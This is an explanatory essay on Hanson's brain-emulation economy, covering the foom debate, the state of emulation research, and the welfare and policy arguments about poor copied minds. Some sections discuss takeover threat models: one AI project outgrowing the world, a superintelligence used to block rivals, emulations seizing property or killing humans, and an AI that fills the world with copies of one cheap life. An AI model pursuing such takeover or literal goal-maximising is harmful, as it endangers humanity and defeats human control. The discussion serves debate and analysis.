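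The evidence of obedience would also differ. An employer could review several decades of a person's life before copying her, while an AI's record would consist of its tests and its work so far. Neither record would include much experience of being copied a million times. In a 2016 debate with Hanson, which he described in Econlib (2016), Caplan compared robots to domestic animals, which people have bred to be docile. A commenter objected that breeders can't give a cow hands or a new kind of brain, while engineers can keep improving computers and robots without such limits. The objection applies more strongly to designed AI than to emulations, if emulated minds are as hard to alter as Hanson assumes.

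### Could one project outgrow the world?

Hanson debated this question with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, including guest contributions such as Shulman's on the eviction of the Alices. "Foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind.

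Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. It plans to build a set of tools useful for improving one another, keep the best ones secret and use each version to make the next. Once its costs were low enough, it would start competing openly and take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

The nearest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to make people better at improving computers. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before they were in common use. By Hanson's reasoning, the team had about as good a start as UberTool could hope for, though Engelbart never claimed it could take over the world. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded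 that useful tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few brilliant ideas, and that the small improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson then listed what makes the best competitor pull far ahead. The gap grows if winning once makes it easier to win again, or if success depends on a few crucial design choices. It shrinks if rivals can copy each other, use common standards or need each other's products. The first successful form of life on Earth seems to have eliminated all others. Farming and industry produced much less lopsided results, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

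Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added some of his own, including "recursivity", or how quickly a project's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought recursivity and the advantage that earlier wins bring explained why human brains took over the planet and Engelbart's team didn't. A mouse makes a programmer slightly faster, but she still thinks with the same brain. An AI that discovers a better design for AI could use that design to look for the next one. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term, and saw no reason why AIs should gain more from earlier success than human teams with good tools do.

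This disagreement depends heavily on how fast the economy grows, whichever kind of mind does the work. A project six months ahead of an otherwise equal rival is about 2 per cent larger if the economy doubles every 15 years, but 64 times as large if it doubles every month. If a project that began with a thousandth of world output doubled monthly while everyone else stood still, it would match the rest of the world in ten months. But it would have to supply itself with chips, power and metals throughout, and its rivals would have to fail to copy it. If they could copy each advance within a week, the leader would never be more than about 20 per cent ahead.

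Secrets might be hard to keep in both rows of the table, since a thief could copy the files of a trained AI as well as those of an emulated engineer. In the past few years, AI developers have repeatedly overtaken one another, often within months, which is closer to what Hanson expected than to a single project quietly outgrowing the world. This pattern is weaker evidence about the stage that most concerned Yudkowsky, when AIs do most of the research on their own successors, because a lead of a few months could then matter far more than it does now.

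Even if many emulations shared power at first, they might not keep it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that emulated researchers could invent a self-improving AI. This second breakthrough, after emulation itself, might give one power enough of a lead to take control. Large, tightly coordinated groups like Shulman's superorganisms might also outcompete everyone else. Alternatively, rival powers might unite by treaty, perhaps with copies carrying out joint inspections.

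Participants in the discussion under *Superintelligence 17* disagreed about how long a world of many powers would last. One thought emulations could easily produce such a world but doubted it would last long, because AI research would continue. Another expected the first government to get superintelligent machines to use them to stop others from getting them. A third replied that this assumes a sudden breakthrough, and that if the machines improved gradually, no government might ever get far enough ahead to do so. Katja Grace adds in the guide that Bostrom's brief treatment of multipolar outcomes probably doesn't reflect wider agreement that a singleton is more likely.

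If Bostrom is right about the second leap, emulations arriving first would only postpone the problem of controlling AI. People would have to survive the change to an emulation economy and then, perhaps a year or two later, the change to AI. They might be better prepared for the second change, since fast emulations could do centuries of research in between, though the emulations might be the only ones who had time to prepare.

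### The danger to biological humans

In a world of many agents, biological humans would depend on institutions. Hanson offers the reassurance that societies don't usually kill their retirees and take their savings, but he makes it conditional. In a passage that Caplan quotes, he writes that emulations may be reluctant to attack biological humans if they rely on the same legal and financial systems and keep many social ties to them. Neither condition is certain to last. Emulations could set up separate courts and banks for transactions that take milliseconds, and copies that have lived a thousand subjective years since the original scan might have few human friends.

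Caplan objects that even a very small risk in each generation of emulations adds up quickly in human time. If each generation has a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, he puts the risk at about 40 per cent per calendar year. This implies about 100 generations a year, since 1 − 0.995^100 is 39 per cent. At Hanson's typical speed, an emulation lives through 1,000 years in one calendar year, or about 33 generations of 30 years each. The risk would then be 15 per cent over one year and 28 per cent over two.

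The calculation assumes that each generation of emulations is equally likely to seize human property, whatever earlier generations did. But seizure might become unthinkable after a few peaceful generations, as slavery has in most countries, or more tempting as the emulations' wealth and numbers grew. Still, Caplan is right that Hanson can't simply apply the modern record of how we treat retirees. That record covers perhaps a century, which a typical emulation would experience in about five weeks. Caplan isn't worried, because he expects emulations to be docile.

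After the 2016 debate, Caplan reported in Econlib that Hanson had "eventually admitted" to seeing a 30 per cent chance that emulations would exterminate humanity within a year of their creation. Hanson replied in the comments, "I intended to say at most, not at least", and added that he wasn't sure what he had said. The 30 per cent is therefore his upper limit, and his best guess could be far lower. The limit is still high. Hanson expects the era to last only a year or two, and he apparently would not rule out a 30 per cent chance of extinction during a period when he hopes biological humans will be living comfortably on their investments.

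An agent that controlled the whole world wouldn't need courts or trading partners, so the retiree argument wouldn't apply to it. People's safety would depend on what it wanted. Yudkowsky made this point in his exchange with Hanson, writing that a mind more powerful than all others could still be friendly if it didn't kill people or order them about. Many weaker agents with bad values might be less dangerous than one all-powerful agent with bad values, because they would get in each other's way, but they could also start wars that none of them wanted. Biological humans might die in such a war even if no emulation was hostile to them.

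### What researchers could emulate by late 2026

All of this assumes that emulations exist. Fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and nobody has yet produced a faithful emulation of any animal. The table summarizes the state of research for four species, based mainly on their 2025 report and co-author Max Schons's essay for Asimov Press.

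| Species | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Recorded at once | Best models so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About ten whole animals | About half | Basic movement, without learning |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Whole adult brains | Tens of thousands | Activity in circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, still under correction | About 1 million | Small regions, such as 50,000 neurons of visual cortex |
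| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully corrected | Tiny samples | All neurons in very simplified form, with guessed wiring |

In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated a human-scale network of 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run most AI. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity and ran at 1/120 of normal speed. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, although MRI can't resolve single cells, and gave each neuron about 600 connections, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The run showed that a computer can handle that many simple units, but it didn't reproduce anyone's mind.

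The fly model is much smaller but uses better data. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built it from the complete wiring diagram of the fly's brain, then stimulated its taste neurons as if the fly had found sugar. The resulting pattern of activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. However, the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, and the model didn't fly, court or learn.

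In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and eating, and its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Eon had connected the Berkeley model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, the brain model and the body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. Contact with sugar or dust activates sensory neurons in the brain model, and activity spreads through the network. Software then reads a few hand-picked neurons and translates their activity into commands such as "walk forward" or "groom". The makers of the simulated body had already trained its controllers to carry out these commands. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this, and Eon's model included none of them.

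According to the article, a short list of rules could have replaced the brain model with little visible difference: the fly eats if it touches sugar, grooms if it is dusty, and otherwise walks. Eon conceded in its technical description that the visual activity in the video was "somewhat decorative".

*The digital sphinx*, a study reviewed in the journal eLife, makes a similar criticism by experiment. Its researchers connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body through a trainable layer of software, then trained that layer until the fly walked. Worms have no legs, so the ability to walk must have come from the training. A simulated fly that walks is therefore poor evidence that anyone has emulated a fly's brain. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* asks researchers to agree on definitions and tests of success for such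 claims.

Brain maps keep improving. In September 2026 Google and the Janelia Research Campus released a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord. Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, says it has over 166,000 neurons and roughly 125 million connections. Within days programmers had connected the map to video games, and Leong took their demonstrations as proof of its practical value. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose code he could find. Most of these didn't run the full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that seemed to play the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned one song and made little use of what it saw.

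### The price of a human emulation

The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported in March that Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years. Schons is much less hopeful in his Asimov Press essay, guessing that a convincing mouse emulation will cost about a billion dollars and arrive in the 2030s, and that a human one will cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He calls these figures optimistic and allows for ten times the cost, ten more years for the mouse and 20 to 50 more for the human. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, written about the 2025 report, also estimates "a few decades".

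Mapping the neurons in a brain has become much cheaper. The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in the 1980s, and recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron. At that price a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. Mapping one for a billion dollars would require lowering the cost to about one cent per neuron. Much of the expense is labour, because people have to correct the software's tracing errors, which can take 40 hours for one mouse neuron. A tracing program that Google released in 2025 cuts this work by a factor of about 80. Another method swells the tissue to about 20 times its normal size, so ordinary light microscopes can replace electron microscopes.

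*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that imaging one human brain with today's electron microscopes would take about 190,000 machine-years and cost around $100 billion. Swelling the tissue and using faster light microscopes might reduce this to 16,000 machine-years and $4 billion, though nobody has yet combined the two at the necessary resolution. These estimates are rough, since the AI model Claude helped write the post and drafted most of the appendices containing the detailed calculations.

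A map of a brain would not be enough to make an emulation that could work. Most current models keep the strength of every connection fixed, and according to the post, a human emulation of this kind would probably behave plausibly for seconds or minutes at most. Hanson's short-lived copies need to remember what they are doing for at least an hour. To model learning, researchers would have to measure how neurons change in many different conditions, but the best methods of examining a neuron destroy it. Nobody knows how many measurements would be enough, but a million might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

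The first human emulations might also not be copies of particular people. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains, which would produce a generic human brain without any one person's memories. Such an emulation might interest doctors and neuroscientists, but it would have no legal training, so it couldn't replace Hanson's lawyer. Emulating her would require a scan of her own brain and a model good enough to preserve what she knows.

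Running costs are even further from what the economic scenarios assume. The LessWrong post estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 H100 chips, the kind used for AI, mainly because the state of every synapse has to fit in memory. At $2 per chip per hour, the emulation would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. That is 35,000 times the $10,000 a year that the lawyer in the earlier examples costs. If hardware prices halved every two years, as in Hanson's growth model, they would take about 30 years to fall that far.

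At today's prices, an emulation would cost 3,500 times as much as a human lawyer on $100,000 a year, so emulations couldn't undercut human workers. They couldn't multiply into the billions either, because all the AI chips that the author forecasts will exist at the end of 2026 could run only about 2,000 of them. Communication between chips would limit each emulation to perhaps five times human speed, far below the 1,000 times that Hanson considers typical. Hanson expects hardware designed specially for emulations, which might do much better, but nobody has built it.

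### Could emulations still come first?

Hanson's 2016 scenario depends on emulations arriving while AI is less than halfway to human abilities, which is hard to measure. By late 2026 AI systems could do long stretches of programming and mathematics that people would pay for, but they still needed supervision and couldn't do every part of most jobs. AI could be well short of halfway if measured by whole occupations, yet might be well past it if measured by separate office tasks. By either measure AI is improving rapidly, while human emulation is probably decades away. AI progress would have to slow drastically and stay slow for emulations to arrive first.

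Even in 2016, Hanson seems not to have thought an emulation economy was the most likely future for this century. A commenter on Econlib remembered an interview in which he gave it a 30 per cent chance of arriving by 2100. That figure rests on one reader's memory and is unrelated to the 30 per cent for extinction. Hanson's website still describes emulations as arriving "within perhaps a century".

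It is harder to tell whether Hanson still expects emulations to arrive before human-level AI. He advises Eon, and Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that he reposted a complaint by another Eon adviser, the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, who had warned the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. The repost suggests that Hanson shares the doubts about Eon's fly, but it doesn't show which he expects first.

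Better AI would also speed up emulation, since it can trace neurons and write simulation software. This doesn't help emulations come first, because an AI that could remove most of the obstacles could probably also do many of the jobs that Hanson gives to emulations. Emulations would come first only if AI became excellent at neuroscience and then stalled before it became excellent at much else.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* suggests that emulation could follow human-level AI after six months if everything went right the first time, and after more than a year otherwise. Laboratory neurons take one to three months to mature, chemical preparation of a brain takes weeks, and researchers would want to succeed with mice before destroying a human brain. Schons doubts that AI would speed things up so much, because dozens of steps depend on one another and many involve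 slow chemistry. A year does seem short, since checking that an emulated mouse ages and learns like a real one over twelve months requires watching a real mouse for twelve months.

Political decisions could change the order. If governments stopped AI development for several decades but let emulation research continue, emulations might arrive first. The LessWrong post considers a weaker version, in which a moratorium begins once AI is already advanced and the world finds emulations useful for safety. It gives this a probability of about 1 per cent, calculated by multiplying several guesses. A voluntary slowdown of a few months would make no difference, and a ban on all advanced computing would stop both technologies.

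Spending on the scale of the AI industry's could also bring emulation closer, but investors have little reason to provide it while AI offers a quicker return. Emulation might attract them if AI development hit an obstacle that only a closer imitation of the brain could overcome. Even then, what researchers learned about the brain might get AI development moving again before anyone had scanned a skilled worker's brain.

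If AI comes first, emulations would probably be obsolete as workers from the start. The brain uses much of its capacity to control a body and keep it alive, and running an emulation means paying to simulate all of it. Engineers might train a smaller network to imitate the emulation at a fraction of the cost, but the network would be less of an emulation the more they left out. Some people might still want to be emulated to escape death, and a few clients might insist on a particular human's judgement. Most emulations would then have to live on savings, gifts or public support.

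Hanson's account of competition would still be useful in that case, but it would apply to the table's lower left-hand cell. AIs are already easy to copy, and a better model can make an older one obsolete within months. Customers who can choose between several good AIs will pay little more than the cost of running them, much as Hanson predicted for lawyers. The comparison extends to an emulation's fear of eviction only if AIs can also have something to lose.

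## Whether a large population of poor emulations is good or bad

An emulation can be well or badly off only if it feels something, or at least wants something. Nobody knows whether emulations would be conscious. The physicist Adrian Kent (2019) points out in *Replication Ethics* that a model that works exactly like a brain is certain to be conscious only if functionalism is true, that is, if consciousness depends on how a system processes information and not on what it is made of. Under other theories, the material could matter, and there are no firm facts to decide between these theories and functionalism.

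Caplan doubts that "mere simulations" would be conscious. If they aren't, he writes in Econlib, Hanson's scenario is "very bright", because biological humans would be immensely prosperous and the emulations wouldn't suffer. If they are conscious, he expects their lives to be "hard, if not hellish". He adds that if Hanson were really agnostic about whether emulations are conscious, half of *The Age of Em* would be about biological humans, instead of roughly 2 per cent. Caplan gives no reason in the post for doubting machine consciousness.

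Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, mention that on some accounts a being can matter morally without being conscious. It is also easier to establish that a machine has preferences than that it has feelings, because preferences show in its behaviour. Most of the disagreement about Hanson's scenario, however, is between people who assume that emulations would feel much as we do.

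### Whether low wages mean low welfare

Hanson's workers would be poor but comfortable, since virtual surroundings cost little. He argues that their world does well by the utilitarian measure of how many creatures find their lives worth living, because productive people are happier. The happiness of productive people is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the most productive people today also tend to be healthy, admired and well paid, and any of these could explain it. An emulated lawyer would keep her talent and health but not her high pay, and she would stand out less among a million equally good colleagues.

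Hanson also notes, in a passage that Caplan quotes in Econlib (2016), that a billion people still live near subsistence. They don't seem to think it a good way to live. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) cites surveys in which people in poverty don't share some outsiders' romantic view of it. But their poverty includes hunger and untreated illness, which emulations would escape, so the surveys can't settle the question either.

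In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson asks readers who dislike his scenario to act like thoughtful parents who, before deciding whether to disown a child for refusing to fight for their country, find out how the child lives and thinks. He wants readers to consider what emulations would enjoy and take pride in, and what they would criticise about us. If readers still reject that future, he says he can't confidently tell them they are wrong.

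### Would constant work be pleasant?

Bostrom (2017), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage reprinted from *Superintelligence*, agrees that our distaste for constant work is a poor guide to how emulations would feel. Surveys of living people are only a slightly better guide. On average, people rate their happiness at about 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, and they report more good moods than bad. But owners could adjust their emulations' moods with the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery. The emulations' happiness would then depend on which mood was most profitable.

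Hanson assumes that emulated minds can be changed only slightly, but Bostrom's point doesn't depend on large changes. Employers who can't alter anyone's mood can still choose to copy people whose usual mood makes them productive.

That mood might be pleasant. People in most times and places have been at least moderately happy, which suggests that happiness helped our ancestors survive. Bostrom warns that what helped hunter-gatherers might not help emulations. Perhaps people evolved to be cheerful because it showed others that they were healthy and popular, in which case an employer might have no use for it. Cheerful workers might also be more easily distracted than anxious ones, who would concentrate on avoiding mistakes. In the worst case, Bostrom imagines someone running up a steep treadmill in pain, whose next break is her death in 49 years. But the best workers might instead be joyfully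 eager, and the era could be close to paradise. He claims only that we don't know which is nearer the truth.

Hanson told the journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that emulations would mostly keep human desires, even those that no longer served a purpose. This makes the treadmill less likely, because people who hate their lives seldom do their best work for long. It also means an emulated lawyer who works 12 hours a day could still want children or long holidays she can't afford.

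Bostrom suggests that emulations might need a way to choose death if their lives became permanently worse than nothing. Hanson expects that they would usually have a right to suicide. But if an emulation's clan kept an archive copy from before she despaired, the clan could restart her from that copy, and she would not remember wanting to die.

### Adding up a trillion lives

People could agree on how emulations felt and still disagree about whether creating so many was good. Suppose welfare is measured on a scale where zero means that a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. The figures below are invented.

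| Population | Number of lives | Average welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological humans alone | 1 billion | 100 | 100 billion |
| Emulations alone | 1 trillion | 1 | 1 trillion |
| Both together | 1.001 trillion | 1.1 | 1.1 trillion |

On the total view, the best population is the one with the most welfare overall, so the emulations' world is ten times as good as the humans'. On the average view, the best population is the one with the highest average welfare, so the emulations' world is only a hundredth as good.

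Both views have awkward consequences. When the emulations join the humans in the last row, nobody becomes worse off and a trillion people gain lives worth living, yet average welfare falls from 100 to about 1, which is a disaster on the average view. The average view can also favour creating people who suffer. If everyone alive had a welfare of −10, adding people at −5 would raise the average.

On the total view, the verdict depends on very small differences in welfare. If each emulation's welfare were −1 instead of 1, the total would be −1 trillion, and the emulations' world would be much worse than an empty one. The total would also fall slightly below zero if 2 per cent of the emulations had a welfare of −50 and the rest had 1. Nobody can measure happiness that precisely, so someone who accepts the total view can't yet tell whether Hanson's future would be wonderful or terrible.

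Someone who accepts it might also have to favour emulations over biological humans when resources are scarce. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case where the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 months of life instead of one, and they think this would be a powerful argument for giving the energy to the digital minds.

A person deciding whether to copy herself could also care about averages. The online essay *For The People Who Are Still Alive* expresses a preference for the largest possible share of one's future selves to be happy, but not for having more of them. It also asks whether happy societies should have ten times as many babies, each with a tenth of the quality of life, so that a smaller share of all babies are born into misery. Someone with these attitudes would make few copies of herself if they would earn only subsistence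 wages, but Hanson's argument about selection implies that such people would have few successors.

### The repugnant conclusion

The total view implies what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. However large and happy a population is, some much larger population whose members have lives barely worth living would be better. For example, a trillion lives at welfare 1 have more total welfare than a billion at 100.

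Hanson's 1994 model comes close to producing Parfit's larger population, because his lawyer keeps making copies until she judges the last copy's life only just good enough to create. But if selection then pushes wages even lower, the emulations who accept them might value their lives highly. Near-subsistence wages therefore don't imply near-zero welfare, and the emulations could resemble Parfit's population in income but not in welfare.

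A defender of the scenario can also say that it doesn't require giving up the billion happy people, since biological humans could stay and grow rich. This answers the objection that emulations would replace happier people. But the same hardware could run fewer emulations with shorter hours and some savings, and choosing more but poorer workers instead is the trade that Parfit found repugnant.

Some philosophers avoid the repugnant conclusion by counting a new life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some critical level. If that level is 2, each emulation in the table would make the world worse by 1, even though its life is worth living. Others accept the conclusion and think it makes us uncomfortable because we are bad at imagining large numbers.

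### Do duplicate lives count?

The total view normally counts every life separately, but most of Hanson's workers would come from about 1,000 clans. Kent asks whether repeating a life is as valuable as creating a new one. He imagines a group of 21-year-olds dying of a disease that has spared their brains. Their doctors have just enough time to scan them, and can then either run the rest of one patient, Alice's, life N times or run the rest of N different patients' lives once each. Every run happens in a sealed computer that doesn't affect the outside world, and all of Alice's runs are identical, including any random events.

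If each life has value V and values add up, either choice is worth N × V. Scanning one brain costs less than scanning N, so the doctors should always choose Alice. Kent finds this hard to accept. He calls the view that repeating her life adds no value "replication futility", and the view that it adds some value, but less than new people would, "replication inferiority".

One argument for replication futility is that Alice gains nothing from having the same experiences again. Another is that there may be only one set of experiences, however many computers produce it. If consciousness depends only on information processing, it isn't obvious what counts as a second run. Someone could imagine every wire in a computer split down the middle and say there were now two computers doing the same thing, although nothing had changed.

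Replication inferiority is harder to explain. Boredom makes an eleventh orange worth less than the first, but it can't explain why another Alice would be worth less, because nobody meets the Alices and she doesn't remember her other lives. Kent thinks a billion different people would be better than a billion identical Alices. He would also be only mildly grateful for a promise to replay a future year of his own life. Fairness may be part of the reason, because the doctors would be giving Alice N lives and everyone else none.

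Kent finds some support in Parfit, who thought that dividing into two people would be about as good as ordinary survival, even though it would double the total years lived. Parfit didn't explain why the extra years mattered so little.

Kent argues that if an exact repeat is worth little, then so is a repeat with only a small difference, such as one spot of colour briefly looking different. Making this precise would require a distance d(L, L′) between any two lives, and a rule for valuing a set of lives that gives less credit to those that are close together. Kent doesn't know how to define either. He worries that people could use such a measure to dehumanise groups they dislike, and suggests treating any two people alive today as infinitely far apart.

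He thinks the question could have practical consequences. An AI instructed to create as many human lives as possible might find the person who takes the fewest resources to emulate and run copies of that one life everywhere. Hanson's labour market would similarly make many copies of its most profitable workers.

Members of a clan would have different jobs and colleagues, so Kent's argument about sealed, identical lives doesn't apply to them directly. To illustrate the stakes, though, suppose the trillion emulations, each with a welfare of 1, belong to 1,000 clans of equal size.

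| How much a clan's members count | Total welfare |
|---|---|
| Every member counts fully | 1 trillion |
| Each member after the first counts a tenth | 100 billion |
| The second counts a half, the third a third, and so on | 21,000 |
| The whole clan counts as one life | 1,000 |

In the second row, the emulations' world is exactly as good as that of the billion humans, and in the last two rows it is almost worthless by comparison. The right discount would depend on how far the copies had diverged. A lawyer and a copy who became a detective 30 years ago have led different lives for most of their careers. Fifty copies who each draft a lease and end the same evening differ by only one day's work. Hanson expects short-lived copies like these to do most of the work.

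Kent suggests that his argument might avoid the repugnant conclusion. If lives barely worth living are all drab in the same way, a huge number of them adds much less value than it seems to. This argument applies better to clans of emulations than to Parfit's imagined population, because clan members would be copies of one another.

The argument that repeated experiences count for less is harder to accept for bad lives. Few people would think it harmless to put an emulation through the same torture a thousand more times, unless they believed that all the runs produced a single experience. If repeated suffering counts in full and repeated happiness doesn't, mass copying is riskier than it would seem from adding up the welfare of every copy.

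### Consent by a predecessor

In 1994, Hanson defended low wages partly by appealing to emulations' own choices. In a passage that Hal Finney quotes in the mailing-list post *Re: Upload Economics* (2000), Hanson writes that emulations who copy themselves many times show that they prefer many poorer copies to one richer one. He compares them to parents who choose the expense of children over a life of leisure.

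Finney replied that each decision to copy could be sensible and the outcome still be one that no emulation wanted, because each emulation chooses only whether to make one more copy, not the wage that results from everyone's choices. All of them might prefer a thousand copies earning $1 million each to a million copies earning $1,000 each. Yet if each makes one copy, and the copies do the same, a thousand emulations become about a million after ten rounds. Finney also suspected that the wealth Hanson promised everyone else would come from the copied workers.

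Unlike a child, a copy remembers agreeing to be made, so there is more reason to say she consented. How much this matters depends on whether she is still the same person, and Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one. Even if she is the same person, her agreement covers only what she could foresee. A lawyer who agreed to be copied when lawyers earned $100,000 did not agree to live on $12,000, just as someone who takes a job does not agree to every later pay cut.

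Poverty also weakens later consent. A participant in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion expected that, once wages were low, people facing starvation would agree to extensive experiments on their minds in return for little more than a promise not to leave them in terrible pain. If an emulation would lose her hardware by refusing, her consent is weak evidence that the experiment is good for her.

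### Choosing people who will be content

Employers could avoid some of these problems by copying people who like hard work and want little else. Whether such workers would be well off depends on what welfare is. If it is pleasure, they do well as long as they enjoy their days. They also do well if welfare is getting what one wants, because they want so little. Shulman and Bostrom take this second idea to an extreme by imagining a digital mind whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist. Some philosophers refuse to count such an odd wish toward welfare. A third type of theory holds that a good life must contain particular things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement. A contented lawyer might achieve a lot but have little time for friends.

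It would be a mistake to pity these workers just because most of us would hate their lives. A person who loves drafting contracts isn't worse off because her employer chose her for it. But employers would select for what they could observe and profit from. Caplan expects them to prefer people who serve "uncomplainingly", yet a worker might stay quiet because she is happy, proud, frightened or resigned.

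Wanting to stay alive is also imperfect evidence of a good life. Hanson expects selection to leave mostly emulations who "value life even when life is hard or short". If so, nearly all of them would say they were glad to exist, whether their days were pleasant or merely bearable. How they spent spare money would be better evidence. If a worker used it to run longer during her time off, she probably enjoys being alive. She may not if she used it to be switched off between shifts.

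Bostrom adds in a footnote that a world of constantly happy workers could still be deeply objectionable for other reasons. One reason might be that their lives are very short. A thousand copies who each live for one good day have as many good days in total as one worker who lives for a thousand good days. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that if death is bad in itself, and not only because it cuts off future happiness, rapid replacement causes far more of that harm per year lived.

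### Flawed emulations and caution

Caplan's optimistic view is safe to accept only if one is nearly certain that emulations feel nothing. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a trillion emulations are conscious and have a welfare of −1 each. The expected loss is 100 billion, enough to cancel the total welfare of the billion humans in the first table.

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle for dealing with this uncertainty, initially for emulated animals. According to BioEdge, a bioethics news site, he argues that researchers should assume an emulation could have all the mental properties of the original and treat it accordingly. An emulated mouse would get at least the protection of a laboratory mouse. Researchers could then decide how to treat emulations without first solving the problem of consciousness.

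The first human emulations might need this protection most. Sandberg told Live Science, in *Uploading the Mind*, that early scans could be flawed and produce emulations with brain damage, whom we would have a duty to look after. Researchers might not be allowed to switch these emulations off, and it is unclear whether they could store them while trying to make a better version. Sandberg also warned, in remarks quoted by Gizmodo, that an emulation could have rights but an existence not worth experiencing, or be unable to express what it wanted.

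Speed could make such a mistake much worse. If someone left a suffering emulation running over a weekend at 1,000 times human speed, it would experience about five and a half years of suffering. The earliest emulations would probably run too slowly for this, but researchers would still be testing new versions when faster hardware arrived.

Sandberg's principle might also underestimate the danger, because a flawed emulation could suffer in ways that the original never did. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds might be capable of misery outside the range of human experience.

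Developers would quickly notice an emulation that couldn't speak, but they might overlook one who drafted good leases while feeling constant dread because of an error in how her model simulated the effects of a single hormone. If she rarely complained, an employer could copy her a million times before anyone found the error. She would depend on somebody having both the duty and the authority to check. *Sims and Vulnerability*, a philosophy paper about the creation of emulated minds, argues that their vulnerability is more a problem of designing institutions than of individual ethics.

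Treating every emulation as a person out of caution also has drawbacks. In a laboratory it might slow down research, but in an economy of a trillion workers it could mean supporting all those who lost their jobs. Shulman and Bostrom warn that fast population growth would make claims to such support "effectively insatiable". If emulations turned out to feel nothing, biological humans would have given up food, energy or land for machines that could never benefit.

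## Proposals to prevent poverty and forced deletion

The bioethicist James Hughes thought Hanson had described a future most people would want to prevent. In his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*, he called Hanson's 1994 essay a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson came across the passage in 2006 and objected on a public mailing list, where the two argued for several weeks. *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007) contains the exchange and closing remarks.

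In the essay, Hanson had relied mainly on share ownership to protect biological humans. If they held shares in everything, including the firms that lend to emulations, they could gain more from their investments than they lost in wages. People who own little besides their ability to work could trade a fraction of their future wages for shares in a mutual fund. Hanson admitted that many people might not bother and would later demand that politicians fix their mistake. In that case, he preferred taxing emulations and copies to banning them, and the money would go to those who had lost out. He thought a ban would make the eventual change more sudden and less equal, because hardware would keep improving during the ban and the first few emulations could then fill almost every job before others had a chance.

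Hanson also wanted emulations to live and work among biological humans and use the same institutions, because violence is more common between groups that live apart. He observed that short people could in theory rise up and kill tall people, but they have tall friends and might be the next victims themselves. He therefore warned against especially heavy taxes on emulations, which is a problem if those taxes have to support everyone else.

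According to a footnote, a tax on copies would take from the poor and pay the relatively rich. Whether it takes from the poor depends on whether the government announces it before the copies are made. In the lawyer example, with an elasticity of 2, if the government announces a yearly tax of $1,000 per copy before copying begins, the lowest wage that willing lawyers accept rises from $12,000 to $13,000. Clients therefore pay the tax, and there are about 59 million lawyers instead of 69 million. If the government imposes the tax on 69 million lawyers who already exist, each lawyer pays it out of the $2,000 they have to spare.

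Hughes doubted that people would believe they would be better off, since they had little reason to trust the elites who would control the new wealth. He wanted a basic income, limits on copying, and strong regulation to slow any economy that began doubling every couple of weeks. He also suggested a maximum working week of 50 hours, a ban on drugs or chips that make workers loyal, and a law reserving at least 30 per cent of each emulation's computing time for her own interests. He thought voters should decide such things, and complained that Hanson had barely mentioned them.

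Hughes and Hanson were closer by the end of their exchange. Hughes accepted, with some scepticism, that Hanson had meant to make a forecast. He agreed that rules which raised wages would reduce the number of copies, much as compulsory schooling reduced the economic incentive to have children. Hanson agreed that the scenario was frightening, and denied that he was a libertarian or opposed redistribution. He had started with an unregulated economy because economists usually analyse the simplest case first. He also conceded in *Disagreement Case Study*, a blog post about the exchange, that his essay might have had a subtext he wasn't aware of.

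Hanson and Hughes still disagreed about emulations who would never exist. Hanson thought raising wages would prevent vast numbers of worthwhile lives, and he counted this as a drawback, though not necessarily a decisive one. Hughes replied that only existing people have rights.

### Who counts as poor

Hanson repeatedly asked Hughes whom he would take money from and whom he would give it to. Hughes answered, "Rich to Poor will do nicely thank you." Hanson thought there were at least five ways to decide who was poor in his scenario. Some of them conflict, as these invented figures show.

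| | Yearly income | Yearly cost of staying alive | Income ÷ cost |
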